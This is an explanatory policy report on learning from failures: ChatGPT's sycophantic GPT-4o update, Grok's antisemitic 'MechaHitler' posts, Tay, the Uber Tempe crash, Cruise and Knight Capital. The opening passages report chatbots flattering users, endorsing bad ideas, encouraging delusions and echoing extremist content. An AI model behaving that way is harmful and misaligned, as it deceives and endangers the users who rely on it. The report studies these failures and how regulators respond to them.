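OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 25 April 2025. Users found the new version sycophantic. It flattered them, endorsed bad ideas and encouraged some people's delusions. OpenAI began restoring the previous version three days later and published two explanations within a week. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, described how a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had probably weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Automated tests and a small user trial had produced good results. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and launched anyway. It promised to add one and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch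 even when the metrics were good. It did not publish the underlying data, so outsiders could do little to verify the diagnosis, but other developers could check their own models for the same problem.

On 8 July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, praised Hitler, made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts and temporarily stopped Grok from replying in text. Four days later it explained that an update, active for 16 hours, had told Grok not to fear offending people who were politically correct and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, which led it to echo extremist users. Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, was therefore part of the problem, although Laptop Mag had argued that such prompts would keep Grok from repeating Tay's failure. xAI removed those instructions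 and published the new ones. Its diagnosis was more specific than Lee's but covered only one fault. Within months, Grok's users were mass-producing sexualised images of real people, which better instructions about tone could not have prevented.

### Which responses close off learning

The case for withdrawing a system quickly is strong when it is harming people and nobody yet knows why. Tay was sending about 100 tweets a minute, some of them abusing real people such as the game critic Anita Sarkeesian. Another day online would have provided little beyond entertainment and some data. In the rule for pausing, the harm avoided (*A*) exceeded the benefits lost (*B*), so the pause was justified even if Microsoft learned nothing from it. The company could also keep working in private, and XiaoIce and Zo soon gave it far more conversations to study than Tay would have.

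Microsoft has acknowledged, however, that private work has a limit. Lee wrote in 2016 that developers have to improve AI with many people, often in public. Scott told Roose in 2023 that nobody could have discovered some of the Bing chatbot's behaviour in a laboratory. Some members of the public will spend hours trying to corrupt a chatbot for fun, which employees and paid testers rarely do. A developer that withdraws a system for good therefore loses some evidence that it cannot easily replace. A gradual return, such as Microsoft's raising of Bing's limits over time, preserves more of it.

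Blocking the outputs or topics that expose a fault can hinder learning from it for longer than withdrawing the product. People notice when a product is withdrawn, and its developer has to fix something before bringing it back. Google Photos worked well enough without the label "gorilla" that Google left the block in place for years. Microsoft likewise had Zo refuse to discuss religion, so it did not have to find out whether the chatbot could do so decently. But blocking is a sensible first step if the developer sets a date for lifting the block and keeps testing the fault in the meantime.

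Other developers can't learn what went wrong from either response. Misha Bilenko, head of AI research at the Russian technology company Yandex, called Tay a boon to makers of AI assistants because it had exposed the danger of users teaching a bot offensive phrases, according to MIT Technology Review's *Microsoft's neo-Nazi sexbot was a great lesson for makers of AI assistants*. But those makers learned the lesson from screenshots and press reports, and it may have been partly wrong. Microsoft could have named the repeat command without helping attackers, who had already posted instructions for it on 4chan. The main obstacle to learning from Tay was the lack of a diagnosis, which Microsoft could have published whether or not it switched Tay back on.

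## Accident investigation: the Uber death in Tempe and automated driving

After an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Uber gave the car's data to the NTSB, which published what the software did at each moment before the impact. By contrast, nobody outside Microsoft learned exactly why Tay failed. The Tempe case is therefore a good test of how much companies and governments change when they know why a system failed.

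### The last six seconds

Just before 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018, the car was driving itself at about 44 mph in the right-hand lane of a dry, lit road, on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test route. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road from the left. The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip.

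| Seconds before impact | Software's classification of Herzberg | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
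| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Car plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Car detects an emergency but holds back braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Car sounds a warning and plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Operator turns the wheel |

The sensors tracked Herzberg until the crash, but the software could not correctly predict her path. It normally predicted an object's path from the object's past positions and the usual goal of objects of that kind. Whenever it reclassified an object, it discarded the past positions. It then predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would travel along the lane, and that an unknown object would stay where it was. Herzberg had been walking steadily across the road for more than four seconds before the software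 predicted a collision.

Uber had programmed the car to wait one second before braking hard, in case the alarm was false. It would then brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision within set limits. It could not, so it sounded a warning and began to slow gently. It hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

A rough calculation indicates that, without the restrictions on braking, full braking would probably have led to a near miss or a much gentler collision. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was travelling at 43 mph and was about 22 metres from the point of impact. Tempe police found that it could decelerate at 0.92 g on that road. If the brakes had reached full force after a fifth of a second, the car would have arrived about 0.4 seconds later, at roughly 14 mph. Macrae (2022), in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent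 Systems*, cites a police calculation that Herzberg needed to walk only 2.1 feet further to be clear, which would take about half a second.

Even without the one-second wait, the car would have hit her at about 35 mph, because Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up. Uber later removed the wait and quadrupled the limit. It reported no increase in false alarms, although by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph.

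### The two missing safeguards

The car was a Volvo with its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Volvo's braking system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but the British research centre Thatcham Research got similar results on a track with a dummy pushing a bicycle. Uber had solved both compatibility problems by the time it resumed testing nine months after the crash, so it could probably have solved them beforehand.

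The other safeguard was the operator, Rafaela Vasquez. Video from inside the car showed her looking down for 34 per cent of the time it was moving, including 23 glances in the last three minutes. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its records showed no interaction at that time. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start to respond.

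Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber had rewarded her for her performance a few months earlier. Her inattention is an example of automation complacency, psychologists' term for careless monitoring of a system that seems reliable. Uber relied on an operator's constant attention to make up for known weaknesses in its software, although research had long shown that people are bad at sustaining such attention.

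### The NTSB's findings and recommendations

The NTSB attributed Uber's part in the crash to an inadequate safety culture. The self-driving unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations also managed safety, despite having no experience in safety management. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Uber's policy required drug tests before employment and after a crash, but Vasquez had neither. The NTSB found no sign that drugs had affected her and treated the missing tests only as evidence that Uber applied its own rules loosely.

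The NTSB also listed two contributing factors outside the company. Herzberg had crossed outside a crosswalk, and a high level of methamphetamine in her blood may have impaired her judgement. Arizona's transport department had also supervised testing too little. The state did not require companies to apply before testing with an operator on board. On 1 March 2018, less than three weeks before the crash, its governor had issued an order that set some new conditions, but only for cars with nobody inside.

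The NTSB made six recommendations:

- The federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), should require companies to submit a safety self-assessment before testing on public roads.
- NHTSA should evaluate these assessments, including how companies keep operators attentive.
- Arizona should require an application that sets out how a company will manage the risks of crashes and inattentive operators.
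- Arizona should have experts review each application before granting a permit.
- The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators, which represents state officials, should encourage other states to do the same.
- Uber should finish introducing a safety management system, a formal process for finding and controlling risks across the company.

The self-assessments already existed but were voluntary. Only 16 companies had submitted one, while 62 held permits to test in California. The NTSB (2019) asked for replies within 90 days in its December 2019 letters to the recipients, but it had no power to enforce its requests.

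### Macrae's analysis of one crash

Macrae used the Tempe investigation to look for weaknesses that other autonomous systems might share. He analysed 48 public documents, including NTSB reports, Uber's own safety reviews and investigative journalism. He labelled each factor that contributed to the crash, then merged similar labels into 24 broader patterns of failure, which he grouped under five sources of risk: the structure of the system, the organisation, the technology, what people know about the system, and culture.

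Many of the patterns would be easy to miss in a list of faults to repair. For example, Uber could put new software on public roads before it had passed a defined set of track tests, so a programming error could quickly endanger pedestrians. Macrae calls this "test permeability". Under "invisible automation", he notes that the car did not alert the operator when it had detected a hazard and was delaying its response. An alarm at that moment would have come a second earlier. Macrae also points out that when Uber removed the second operator, it lost both a second pair of eyes and a colleague who might have objected to the use of a phone.

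Makers of other systems can turn these patterns into questions. A hospital could ask whether a diagnostic tool is safe only if a tired doctor checks every result, or whether the tool doesn't show how uncertain its results are. *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems* (Macrae, 2024) extended the framework to AI in healthcare in this way and added patterns of resilience that may counter the risks.

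The analysis is more useful for suggesting what to look for than for establishing what caused the crash. Macrae studied only a programme whose car had killed someone, so some of the 24 patterns may have been just as common at companies whose cars never hit a pedestrian. He calls the framework provisional, and an obvious next step would be to count the same patterns in programmes with good safety records. Still, studying a single death yielded lessons that went far beyond one software fix, which fits Haunschild and Sullivan's finding that airlines learned more from accidents with varied causes.

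### Who took the blame

Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks of the crash. A year later, an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for charging the company. In 2020 a grand jury indicted Vasquez, the only person to face criminal charges, for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to a lesser charge, endangerment, in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

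Elish had already used the case in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) to describe a wider pattern. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame, which protects the reputations of the technology and its designers.

Her main examples are older. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level, which the operators needed to know. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots in control. They stalled the plane, and it fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. American news reports focused more on the pilots' confusion than on the design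 of the controls, which did not let either pilot feel what the other was doing.

Elish also describes a case in which the operators escaped blame. In the mid-1980s, a software error caused a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, to give patients massive overdoses. The technicians could not have known that it had malfunctioned, and investigators had spent months on the cause before the public heard about it. She concludes that misplaced blame is most likely straight after a highly publicised accident, before anyone has investigated.

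The first days after the Tempe crash fit this description. Early headlines said a self-driving car had killed a pedestrian. After video showed Vasquez looking down, coverage turned to her, and Tempe's police chief said Uber was probably not at fault. The NTSB's preliminary report on the software came two months later. But Elish relies on selected headlines rather than a count of coverage, so it is hard to say how completely the focus shifted.

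Vasquez fits the idea less well than the pilots or the reactor operators do. They were trying to control a system that gave them poor information, whereas she had a clear view of the road and was breaking a rule she knew about. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause after a full investigation. Elish argues more convincingly that Uber's managers had more control over the risk than Vasquez did. They chose to test with one operator, to rely on her attention and to leave the recordings mostly unwatched. In MIT Technology Review's *When algorithms mess up, the nearest human gets the blame* (2019), Elish asked who should bear the risk of companies' technological experiments, and in Arizona's criminal courts Vasquez bore all of it.

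Prosecuting Vasquez doesn't seem to have reduced what people learned from the crash, although a company that can blame an employee has less reason to examine itself. Uber had changed its software, training and management well before the indictment, and the NTSB, which does not determine legal liability, had already published its findings. The prosecution may still discourage operators from speaking openly to investigators after future crashes.

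### What happened to testing

Uber stopped testing in all its cities the day after the crash. Toyota paused its tests on US public roads, saying the death might upset its test drivers. The chipmaker Nvidia and the start-up nuTonomy also paused their tests. Arizona suspended Uber's permission to test eight days after the crash, and Uber closed its Arizona operation in May.

When Uber returned to public roads in December 2018, it tested on a one-mile loop near its Pittsburgh headquarters, at up to 25 mph and with two people in each car. It was still confined to that loop in November 2019, so it lost much more road experience than it would have from the nine-month pause alone. Uber had also adopted a new camera system that sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds. Any employee could now ask for testing to stop.

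In December 2020 Uber handed its self-driving unit to Aurora, a rival developer, and invested $400 million in Aurora as part of the deal. The crash probably contributed to the decision by slowing the programme and damaging its reputation, but the unit was also losing large sums, the pandemic had cut Uber's income from rides, and the company was under pressure to make a profit. In April 2019, a year after Herzberg's death, investors had still valued the unit at $7.25 billion. Uber might well have given up the project at about the same time without the crash.

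The crash may have helped to end Uber's programme, but other companies kept learning about automated driving. Waymo began a paid service in the Phoenix suburbs, near the crash site, in December 2018, and opened rides without a human driver to the general public there in October 2020. Aurora, which had taken on Uber's engineers, started running driverless trucks in Texas in 2025. Uber now offers rides in Waymo's cars through its own app.

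### Which rules can be traced to the crash

| Measure | Date | Link to the crash |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona's suspension of Uber | March 2018 | Direct, but limited to one company |
| California's rules for cars without a driver | April 2018 | None: officials had approved them in February |
| Pennsylvania's guidance on testing | July 2018 | Strong influence on its content |
| Failure of the federal bill on automated cars | December 2018 | Possible, but senators were already blocking it |
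| Industry guidance on test drivers | November 2019 | Probable, because it dealt with the same fault |
| UL 4600 safety standard | April 2020 | Weak |
| Federal order on reporting crashes | June 2021 | Partial at most |

The best evidence of the crash's influence comes from Pennsylvania. Members of the state's task force on automated cars told the NTSB that the crash and Uber's way of testing had significantly influenced their guidance. The state had set up the task force in 2016, so some guidance would probably have appeared anyway. In the guidance, the state asked companies how they would deal with tired or inattentive operators. For testing above 25 mph, it called for a second person in the front seat or extra training for a single operator. Applying for a permit was voluntary, but all six companies testing in the state applied, and officials asked each for more information before approving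 it. By November 2019 all six were using two operators.

The crash's effect on the federal bill is harder to judge. The House of Representatives passed its version in September 2017, and a Senate committee approved another the following month. Both would have let companies put many more cars without features such as a steering wheel on the road, and would have limited states' power to regulate how automated cars perform. Some Democratic senators were blocking the Senate bill over safety before Herzberg died. The crash gave them a vivid example and may have made a compromise harder, but their opposition could easily have defeated the bill without it.

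UL 4600 sets out how a company should build a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its automated product is acceptably safe. The standard covers topics including risk analysis and design, but it concentrates on finished vehicles that need no human supervision. It was not meant to give full guidance on supervised road tests, where Uber had failed. An industry consortium's guidance on choosing, training and supervising test drivers addressed that failure much more directly.

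Herzberg's death was probably one of many reasons for NHTSA's 2021 order requiring companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. The order also covered driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot, which had been involved in several deaths by then, including Joshua Brown's in 2016. It came three years after Tempe, under a new administration.

Governments mostly did not adopt the NTSB's recommendations. NHTSA kept the self-assessments voluntary. In 2020 it started a voluntary scheme for companies to publish information about their tests, and in January 2025 it proposed another voluntary programme. Arizona put its rules for automated cars into law in 2021 but still did not require the expert review that the NTSB had asked for. Uber had begun its safety management system but expected to finish it only in 2024, and it sold its self-driving unit before then. The road's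 central reservation had contained a decorative brick path that looked like a place to cross, and Tempe replaced it with rocks.

### Cruise and the cost of withholding information

On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a person in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but hit her too. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

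The first collision was the human driver's fault, and few drivers could have avoided the second. The dragging was the car's failure, and Cruise did not make clear to regulators that it had happened. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said Cruise had shown it video only up to the car's first stop, and that the department had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had shown the whole video. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that staff had meant to rely on the video to inform officials, that poor internet connections may have stopped officials from seeing all of it, and that nobody had described the dragging aloud.

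The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, citing safety and the missing information. Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide, its chief executive resigned, and it cut about a quarter of its staff. It later paid a $1.5 million federal penalty for incomplete crash reports and a $500,000 criminal fine for a false one. The 2021 order required those reports, so it did give regulators a way to punish concealment. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi service, after spending more than $10 billion on the company. It cited the time and money needed to expand in an increasingly competitive market.

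The injury involving a Cruise car did more damage to Cruise than the Tempe death did to Uber, at least in the short term. Uber had given investigators its data and returned to the road within nine months. Cruise had more to lose because it had more cars carrying passengers, so the difference can't be attributed to candour alone. But a software fault alone would have been easier to repair. Cruise issued corrected software to its 950 cars the month after the injury, while regulators' trust took much longer to rebuild. By the end of 2024 Cruise's working driverless service had closed, which is a clearer loss of learning than anything that followed the Tempe death.

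### The record since Tempe

Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat by September 2025, roughly forty times Uber's total at the time of the crash. In early 2026 the company was providing more than 400,000 paid rides a week. It also reports far fewer serious crashes than its benchmark for human drivers. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, studied 25.3 million miles and found 92 per cent fewer claims for bodily injury than for human drivers.

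Deaths alone would still prove little, because only about 1.5 would be expected in 127 million miles at the national human rate. Injuries are common enough to support a firm conclusion, at least for Waymo's cars in the places where they drive. Waymo's record is not evidence of how safe a newer competitor's cars are, such as the robotaxis that Tesla introduced in Austin in June 2025.

Waymo's cars also still make mistakes that a careful human would rarely make. In late 2025 the Austin school district reported that they had illegally passed stopped school buses about 20 times. Waymo recalled its software to correct the fault but declined the district's request to stop driving while children travelled to and from school. Some violations came after an earlier software change that should have prevented them. Under the rule for pausing, the district's request was reasonable because it would have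 suspended service for a few hours a day, and Waymo did not yet know that its repair worked. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo said the car had braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Federal officials opened investigations into both the school bus violations and the collision.

Federal rules remained light, and as of early 2026 no federal standard specified how safely an automated driving system must drive. In 2025, NHTSA had relaxed parts of its crash-reporting order and made exemptions from older vehicle standards easier to get for American-built automated cars. House members were considering a new bill that would require developers to prepare a safety case, which is close to what the NTSB had wanted in 2019.

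### Whether policy over-corrected

It is hard to find an over-correction in this history. The largest candidate is the failure of the federal bill, if the crash caused it, but the benefits lost (*B*) were probably small. The bill's main benefit would have been to allow more cars without ordinary controls, and Waymo built its service with cars that had steering wheels and pedals and so needed no such exemption. The backlash Kalra feared, in which one crash halts the whole industry, did not happen.

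Arizona did too little after the crash. If each of the 62 companies with California permits had to spend $100,000 on an application like the one the NTSB proposed, the total cost would be $6.2 million. US transport officials value preventing one death at roughly $13 million, so the requirement would be worthwhile if it had about an even chance of preventing one. Most companies improved their supervision of test drivers without such a rule, so it would have added less. But the rule matters most for a company that would not improve voluntarily, and such a company can choose where to test. Macrae notes that Uber had gone to Arizona partly for its light regulation, after California revoked its cars' registrations because it was testing them without a permit.

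Federal policy also did too little to make sure human drivers pay attention. Uber and its competitors learned to monitor their test drivers, but millions of ordinary drivers now supervise automation without a colleague beside them or an employer reviewing video of them. In November 2023 a Tesla using the company's "Full Self-Driving" driver-assistance system struck and killed a pedestrian in Rimrock, Arizona. Nearly a year later, NHTSA opened an investigation into how the system performs in poor visibility, including sun glare. The NTSB had recommended in 2017, after Joshua Brown's death, that carmakers find better ways to detect when drivers stop paying attention. Herzberg's death strengthened the case for that recommendation, but as of early 2026 no federal standard required such detection.

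## Enforcement and new rules: Knight Capital and automated trading

Unlike Uber's test programme in Arizona, which had few rules to break, Knight Capital broke a rule that had been in force for a year when its software flooded the US stock market with orders on 1 August 2012. The SEC was already working on another rule, for stock exchanges. The case therefore shows what a failure adds when much of the regulation is already in place or on the way.

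### Forty-five minutes of trading

Knight handled about 10 per cent of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, SMARS, took in customers' orders ("parent" orders) and split them into smaller "child" orders, which it sent to exchanges and other trading venues. On 1 August the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) was starting a programme for small investors' orders, and Knight had written new router code so that its customers could take part. The SEC reconstructed the failure step by step:

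1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code in the router.
2. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that told Power Peg when a parent order was complete. Nobody tested Power Peg afterwards. If anything switched it on, it would now keep sending child orders without end.
3. In 2012 Knight's new code reused the flag that had once activated Power Peg. Knight meant to delete the old code at the same time.
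4. From 27 July Knight installed the new code in stages, but a technician missed one of the router's eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check.
5. From 8:01 on 1 August, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and an error, "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.
6. The market opened at 9:30. Seven servers worked correctly, but on the eighth the flag activated Power Peg. Another part of Knight's systems recorded that the parent orders were complete, but that information never reached the router.
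7. While looking for the cause, staff removed the new code from the seven healthy servers. The flag then activated Power Peg on those servers too.

In 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, covering 397 million shares in 154 stocks. It ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 of the stocks and holding short positions of about $3.15 billion in the other 74. It lost more than $460 million on these positions. Other investors traded at distorted prices. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10 per cent while Knight accounted for over half of the trading.

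In *Introductory Remarks at SEC's Market Technology Roundtable*, Mary Schapiro, then the SEC's chair, attributed the failure to "basic technology 101 issues". It did not involve an unusual trading strategy.

### The rule Knight had already broken

The rule that Knight broke is known as the market access rule. Most of it took effect in July 2011, and the rest that November. Knight fell short of each of its main requirements:

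| What the rule requires | What Knight had |
|---|---|
| Block orders that would exceed the firm's preset capital limit | A $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares collected, with no link to anything that could stop orders |
| Reject erroneous and duplicate orders | Checks in earlier systems, but none that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it |
| Manage the other risks of market access | No written procedure for installing code on the router or deciding when to disconnect it |
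| Review the controls every year and have the chief executive certify them | A certificate that Knight had "processes" to comply, not that its controls did comply |

If Knight's positions grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million in about a second. A limit that automatically blocked further orders would have made the fault almost harmless. Knight relied instead on people watching a screen that did not display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy. The firm had automatic shutdowns only for certain strategies in one trading group.

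Before the rule took effect, Knight's staff had concluded that the firm complied with it. They had listed the existing controls and confirmed that these worked, but had not considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011, ten months before the larger failure, another trading desk accidentally used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that desk's system and added an item to a checklist, but it did not ask whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

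In October 2013 Knight agreed to pay $12 million and hire an independent consultant, without admitting or denying the findings. It was the SEC's first case under the rule, but exchanges had already begun enforcing it. According to WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, Nasdaq settled a case against the broker Jefferies in December 2011, before Knight's failure.

The Knight case broadened how brokers had to interpret the existing rule, which is probably its clearest effect on regulation. The SEC had published no formal guidance on the rule, and the rule's specific requirements concerned orders and capital rather than software development. By penalising Knight for installing software without checks, leaving old code in place and having no emergency procedure, the SEC signalled that the rule covered all three. WilmerHale advised other brokers to compare their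 own controls with the findings.

### Knight and the flash crash as rival causes

Many of the safeguards in place by late 2012 were responses to the flash crash of May 2010. They included circuit breakers, which pause trading in a stock after a sharp price move, and clearer rules about which trades exchanges could cancel. Schapiro also listed the market access rule among the measures taken since the crash, although the SEC had proposed it earlier.

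People still disagree about what caused the flash crash. AI Incident Database's *Incident 28* names both a fund company's selling algorithm and Navinder Sarao, a London trader whom police arrested only in 2015. The uncertainty matters little for the circuit breakers, which pause a stock regardless of why its price moved. In a statement quoted in CMS's *SEC* (2012), Schapiro said that the circuit breakers and the cancellation rules had helped limit the damage from Knight's failure.

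In the same statement she asked her staff to "accelerate ongoing efforts" on a rule for the systems of exchanges and other trading venues, which became Regulation Systems Compliance and Integrity, or Regulation SCI. Since 1989 the SEC had relied on a voluntary inspection programme created after the 1987 stock market crash. In 2004 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had recommended making it compulsory. The idea of a compulsory programme was therefore at least eight years old when Knight's failure helped to open a policy window, a short period in which attention, a ready proposal and political will coincide.

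The SEC's own documents give Knight a much smaller role in the regulation than in the roundtable that preceded it:

| Measure | Events the SEC cited | Knight's place |
|---|---|---|
| Technology roundtable, October 2012 | Knight's failure | The SEC announced the roundtable two days after it |
| Regulation SCI, proposed March 2013 | The flash crash, a hack of Nasdaq, the failed or delayed share launches of BATS and Facebook, and Superstorm Sandy | Footnotes, mainly on whether to include brokers |
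| Regulation SCI, adopted November 2014 | Mostly newer outages, including a halt of more than three hours in all Nasdaq-listed shares | A footnote about financial losses |

Law firms simplified this history differently when they summarised the regulation for clients. Arnold & Porter's *SEC Makes Cybersecurity Mandatory for Securities Exchanges* (2014) cited Knight as the example of the failures behind the regulation, while Bracewell's *SEC Adopts Regulation Systems Compliance and Integrity* cited the flash crash. The official record supports a longer list of failures. The SEC would probably have adopted a similar regulation without Knight, though perhaps later.

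Officials also disagreed about how badly the old system had worked. *Developing Solutions to Ensure that the Automated Systems of Our Marketplace*, a statement from the day of the proposal published on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, said the voluntary programme "has failed". In the proposal itself, *Regulation Systems Compliance and Integrity* (2013), the SEC called the programme generally successful but said it could not ensure compliance.

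### Kill switches

Participants at the roundtable discussed kill switches, which let an exchange stop accepting a firm's orders once the firm passes a set limit. At least ten of the comment letters to the SEC supported the idea. One came from a group that included the main exchanges and large trading firms such as Goldman Sachs and Citadel.

BusinessTech's *Glitch kill-switches aren’t a “big red easy button”* quotes a Nasdaq executive, Anna Ewing, who warned against thinking of kill switches in those terms. Knight's case shows some of the difficulties with using them. An exchange sees only the orders that reach it, and Knight was sending orders to several venues. Knight also normally traded so much that any limit on its total trading would have had to be loose. A limit for each stock would have been more sensitive, since Knight was making more than half of the trades in some stocks. But cutting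 off a large broker also strands its customers' orders and may stop it from selling shares it never meant to buy. A federal power to halt AI models would raise a similar problem if people depended on the halted model.

Knight was in the best position to stop the router because it could see all the orders going in and coming out. The SEC faulted the firm for having no procedure for stopping it. US exchanges introduced kill switches over the following years, often as optional tools for their members. The idea had support before Nasdaq's long halt in August 2013, but that outage gave the exchanges a reason to act beyond the Knight incident.

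### How far Regulation SCI would have reached

Regulation SCI requires the organisations it covers to test their systems, plan for disasters, review their controls every year, correct failures, and report them to the SEC. According to Gibson Dunn (2014), it covers about 44 organisations, including 18 exchanges and 14 alternative trading systems (private venues that match buyers and sellers). It does not generally cover brokers.

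Regulation SCI would most likely not have covered Knight's faulty router. Knight ran two alternative trading systems, Knight Match and Knight BondPoint. Knight Match could have come under the regulation if it had handled enough trading, for example 1 per cent of all trading in US-listed shares. BondPoint may have been exempt, because the final version excluded venues that trade only corporate or municipal bonds. Even if one of the venues had qualified, the regulation would have covered that venue's systems, but the router served Knight's wider brokerage business.

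The SEC acknowledged in its proposal that a failure at a large broker could spread across the market. It left most brokers out because the market access rule already addressed some of the same risks, but it asked whether it should include them later. The NYSE wanted the regulation to cover brokers that execute customers' orders themselves, which compete with it. *Meeting with Representatives of GETCO LLC and Knight Capital Group* (Tinaves, 2013) records that representatives of Knight and the trading firm GETCO discussed the proposal with SEC staff in April 2013. KCG, formed when the two firms merged that July, later argued for narrower coverage than the SEC had proposed.

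Extending the regulation to Knight might not have prevented the failure. An existing rule already required Knight to have reasonable controls, and the firm had reviewed them without noticing the gap. A second duty to review them would have helped only if it led somebody to examine the router. Specific testing requirements would have been more likely to prevent the failure.

In 2023 the SEC proposed extending Regulation SCI to the largest brokers, but it withdrew the proposal in June 2025. More than a decade after Knight's failure, brokers' trading systems were still mainly subject to the market access rule.

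### The withdrawn rule for futures trading

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, considered the most intrusive rules but later dropped them. In September 2013 it asked for comments on the risks of automated trading, and in November 2015 it proposed Regulation Automated Trading. The proposal would have required risk controls at trading firms, brokers and exchanges, made some firms that traded only their own money register, and let officials obtain firms' source code without a subpoena.

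Trading firms regarded their code as a trade secret, and one commissioner, Christopher Giancarlo, opposed giving officials such easy access to it. The CFTC narrowed the proposal in 2016 and withdrew it in June 2020. That December it adopted a short set of principles that make exchanges responsible for preventing and limiting disruptions from electronic trading.

Knight was part of the background to this effort, but the flash crash gave the CFTC a more direct reason to act because it spread to shares from a futures market that the CFTC supervised. Knight's failure fell under the SEC. By 2020 both events were at least eight years old, and the proposal failed despite them.

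### Whether the rules over-corrected

Some critics thought regulators were causing the errors they wanted to prevent. In Fortune's *In Knight Capital fiasco a flurry of rule changes* (2012), the finance professor James Angel and others argued that even sophisticated firms could not keep up with constant rule changes. Knight's new code was for a programme the SEC had approved only 29 days before its launch. But the tight schedule does not explain why Knight had left a dangerous function in its router for nine years, and a single check of the servers would have caught the missed update.

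Most objections to Regulation SCI concerned its cost and breadth. The SEC's final version, *Regulation Systems Compliance and Integrity* (2014), reduced the reporting of minor incidents, replaced 30 days' notice of system changes with quarterly reports, and dropped a demand for access to companies' systems. The SEC refused to exempt small exchanges, because brokers may have to send orders to any exchange that offers the best price. Some companies wanted the regulation to cover only the most critical institutions. The SEC kept the wider coverage but imposed the strictest duties only on critical systems.

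These costs were probably bearable, by a rough calculation. If each of the 44 organisations spent an extra $2 million a year, the total would be $88 million. UBS, Knight and Citigroup together claimed losses of about $410 million after Nasdaq's systems failed during the Facebook share launch. If every dollar lost were a dollar of harm to society, preventing one such failure every four or five years would cover the cost.

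But much of a trading loss is somebody else's gain. When Knight bought shares too high and sold them too low, the firms on the other side of the trades profited. The expected harm prevented (*H*) should therefore include distorted prices, lost confidence and the danger of a large broker collapsing, but not Knight's whole $460 million. This weakens the case for expensive rules much more than the case for controls that cost almost nothing, such as having a second technician check eight servers. Written descriptions and certificates cost more, and Knight's chief executive signed a certificate without noticing that its wording was wrong.

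Errors have continued under both rules:

- In August 2013 Goldman Sachs sent about 16,000 mispriced options orders and lost $38 million. It later paid a $7 million penalty under the market access rule.
- From late 2012 to mid-2014 Merrill Lynch caused at least 15 sudden price swings, and in 2016 it paid $12.5 million. One of its limits allowed an order for 5 million shares in a stock that normally traded about 79,000 a day.
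- In January 2023 a manual error involving the NYSE's backup system disrupted the opening of trading in more than 250 securities, although the exchange had been subject to Regulation SCI for over seven years.

These cases show that firms can have a control and still set it badly, but not how many errors the rules prevented. US stockbrokers have had no publicly known software failure as costly as Knight's since 2012, but neither have US futures traders, whom the market access rule does not cover. Such failures are rare, and futures exchanges have their own controls, so this comparison cannot show whether the rule works.

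The evidence does not point to a serious over-correction. The market access rule required controls that would have saved Knight far more than they cost, and the SEC softened Regulation SCI after hearing objections. The CFTC's demand for source code could have been an over-correction, but it never took effect.

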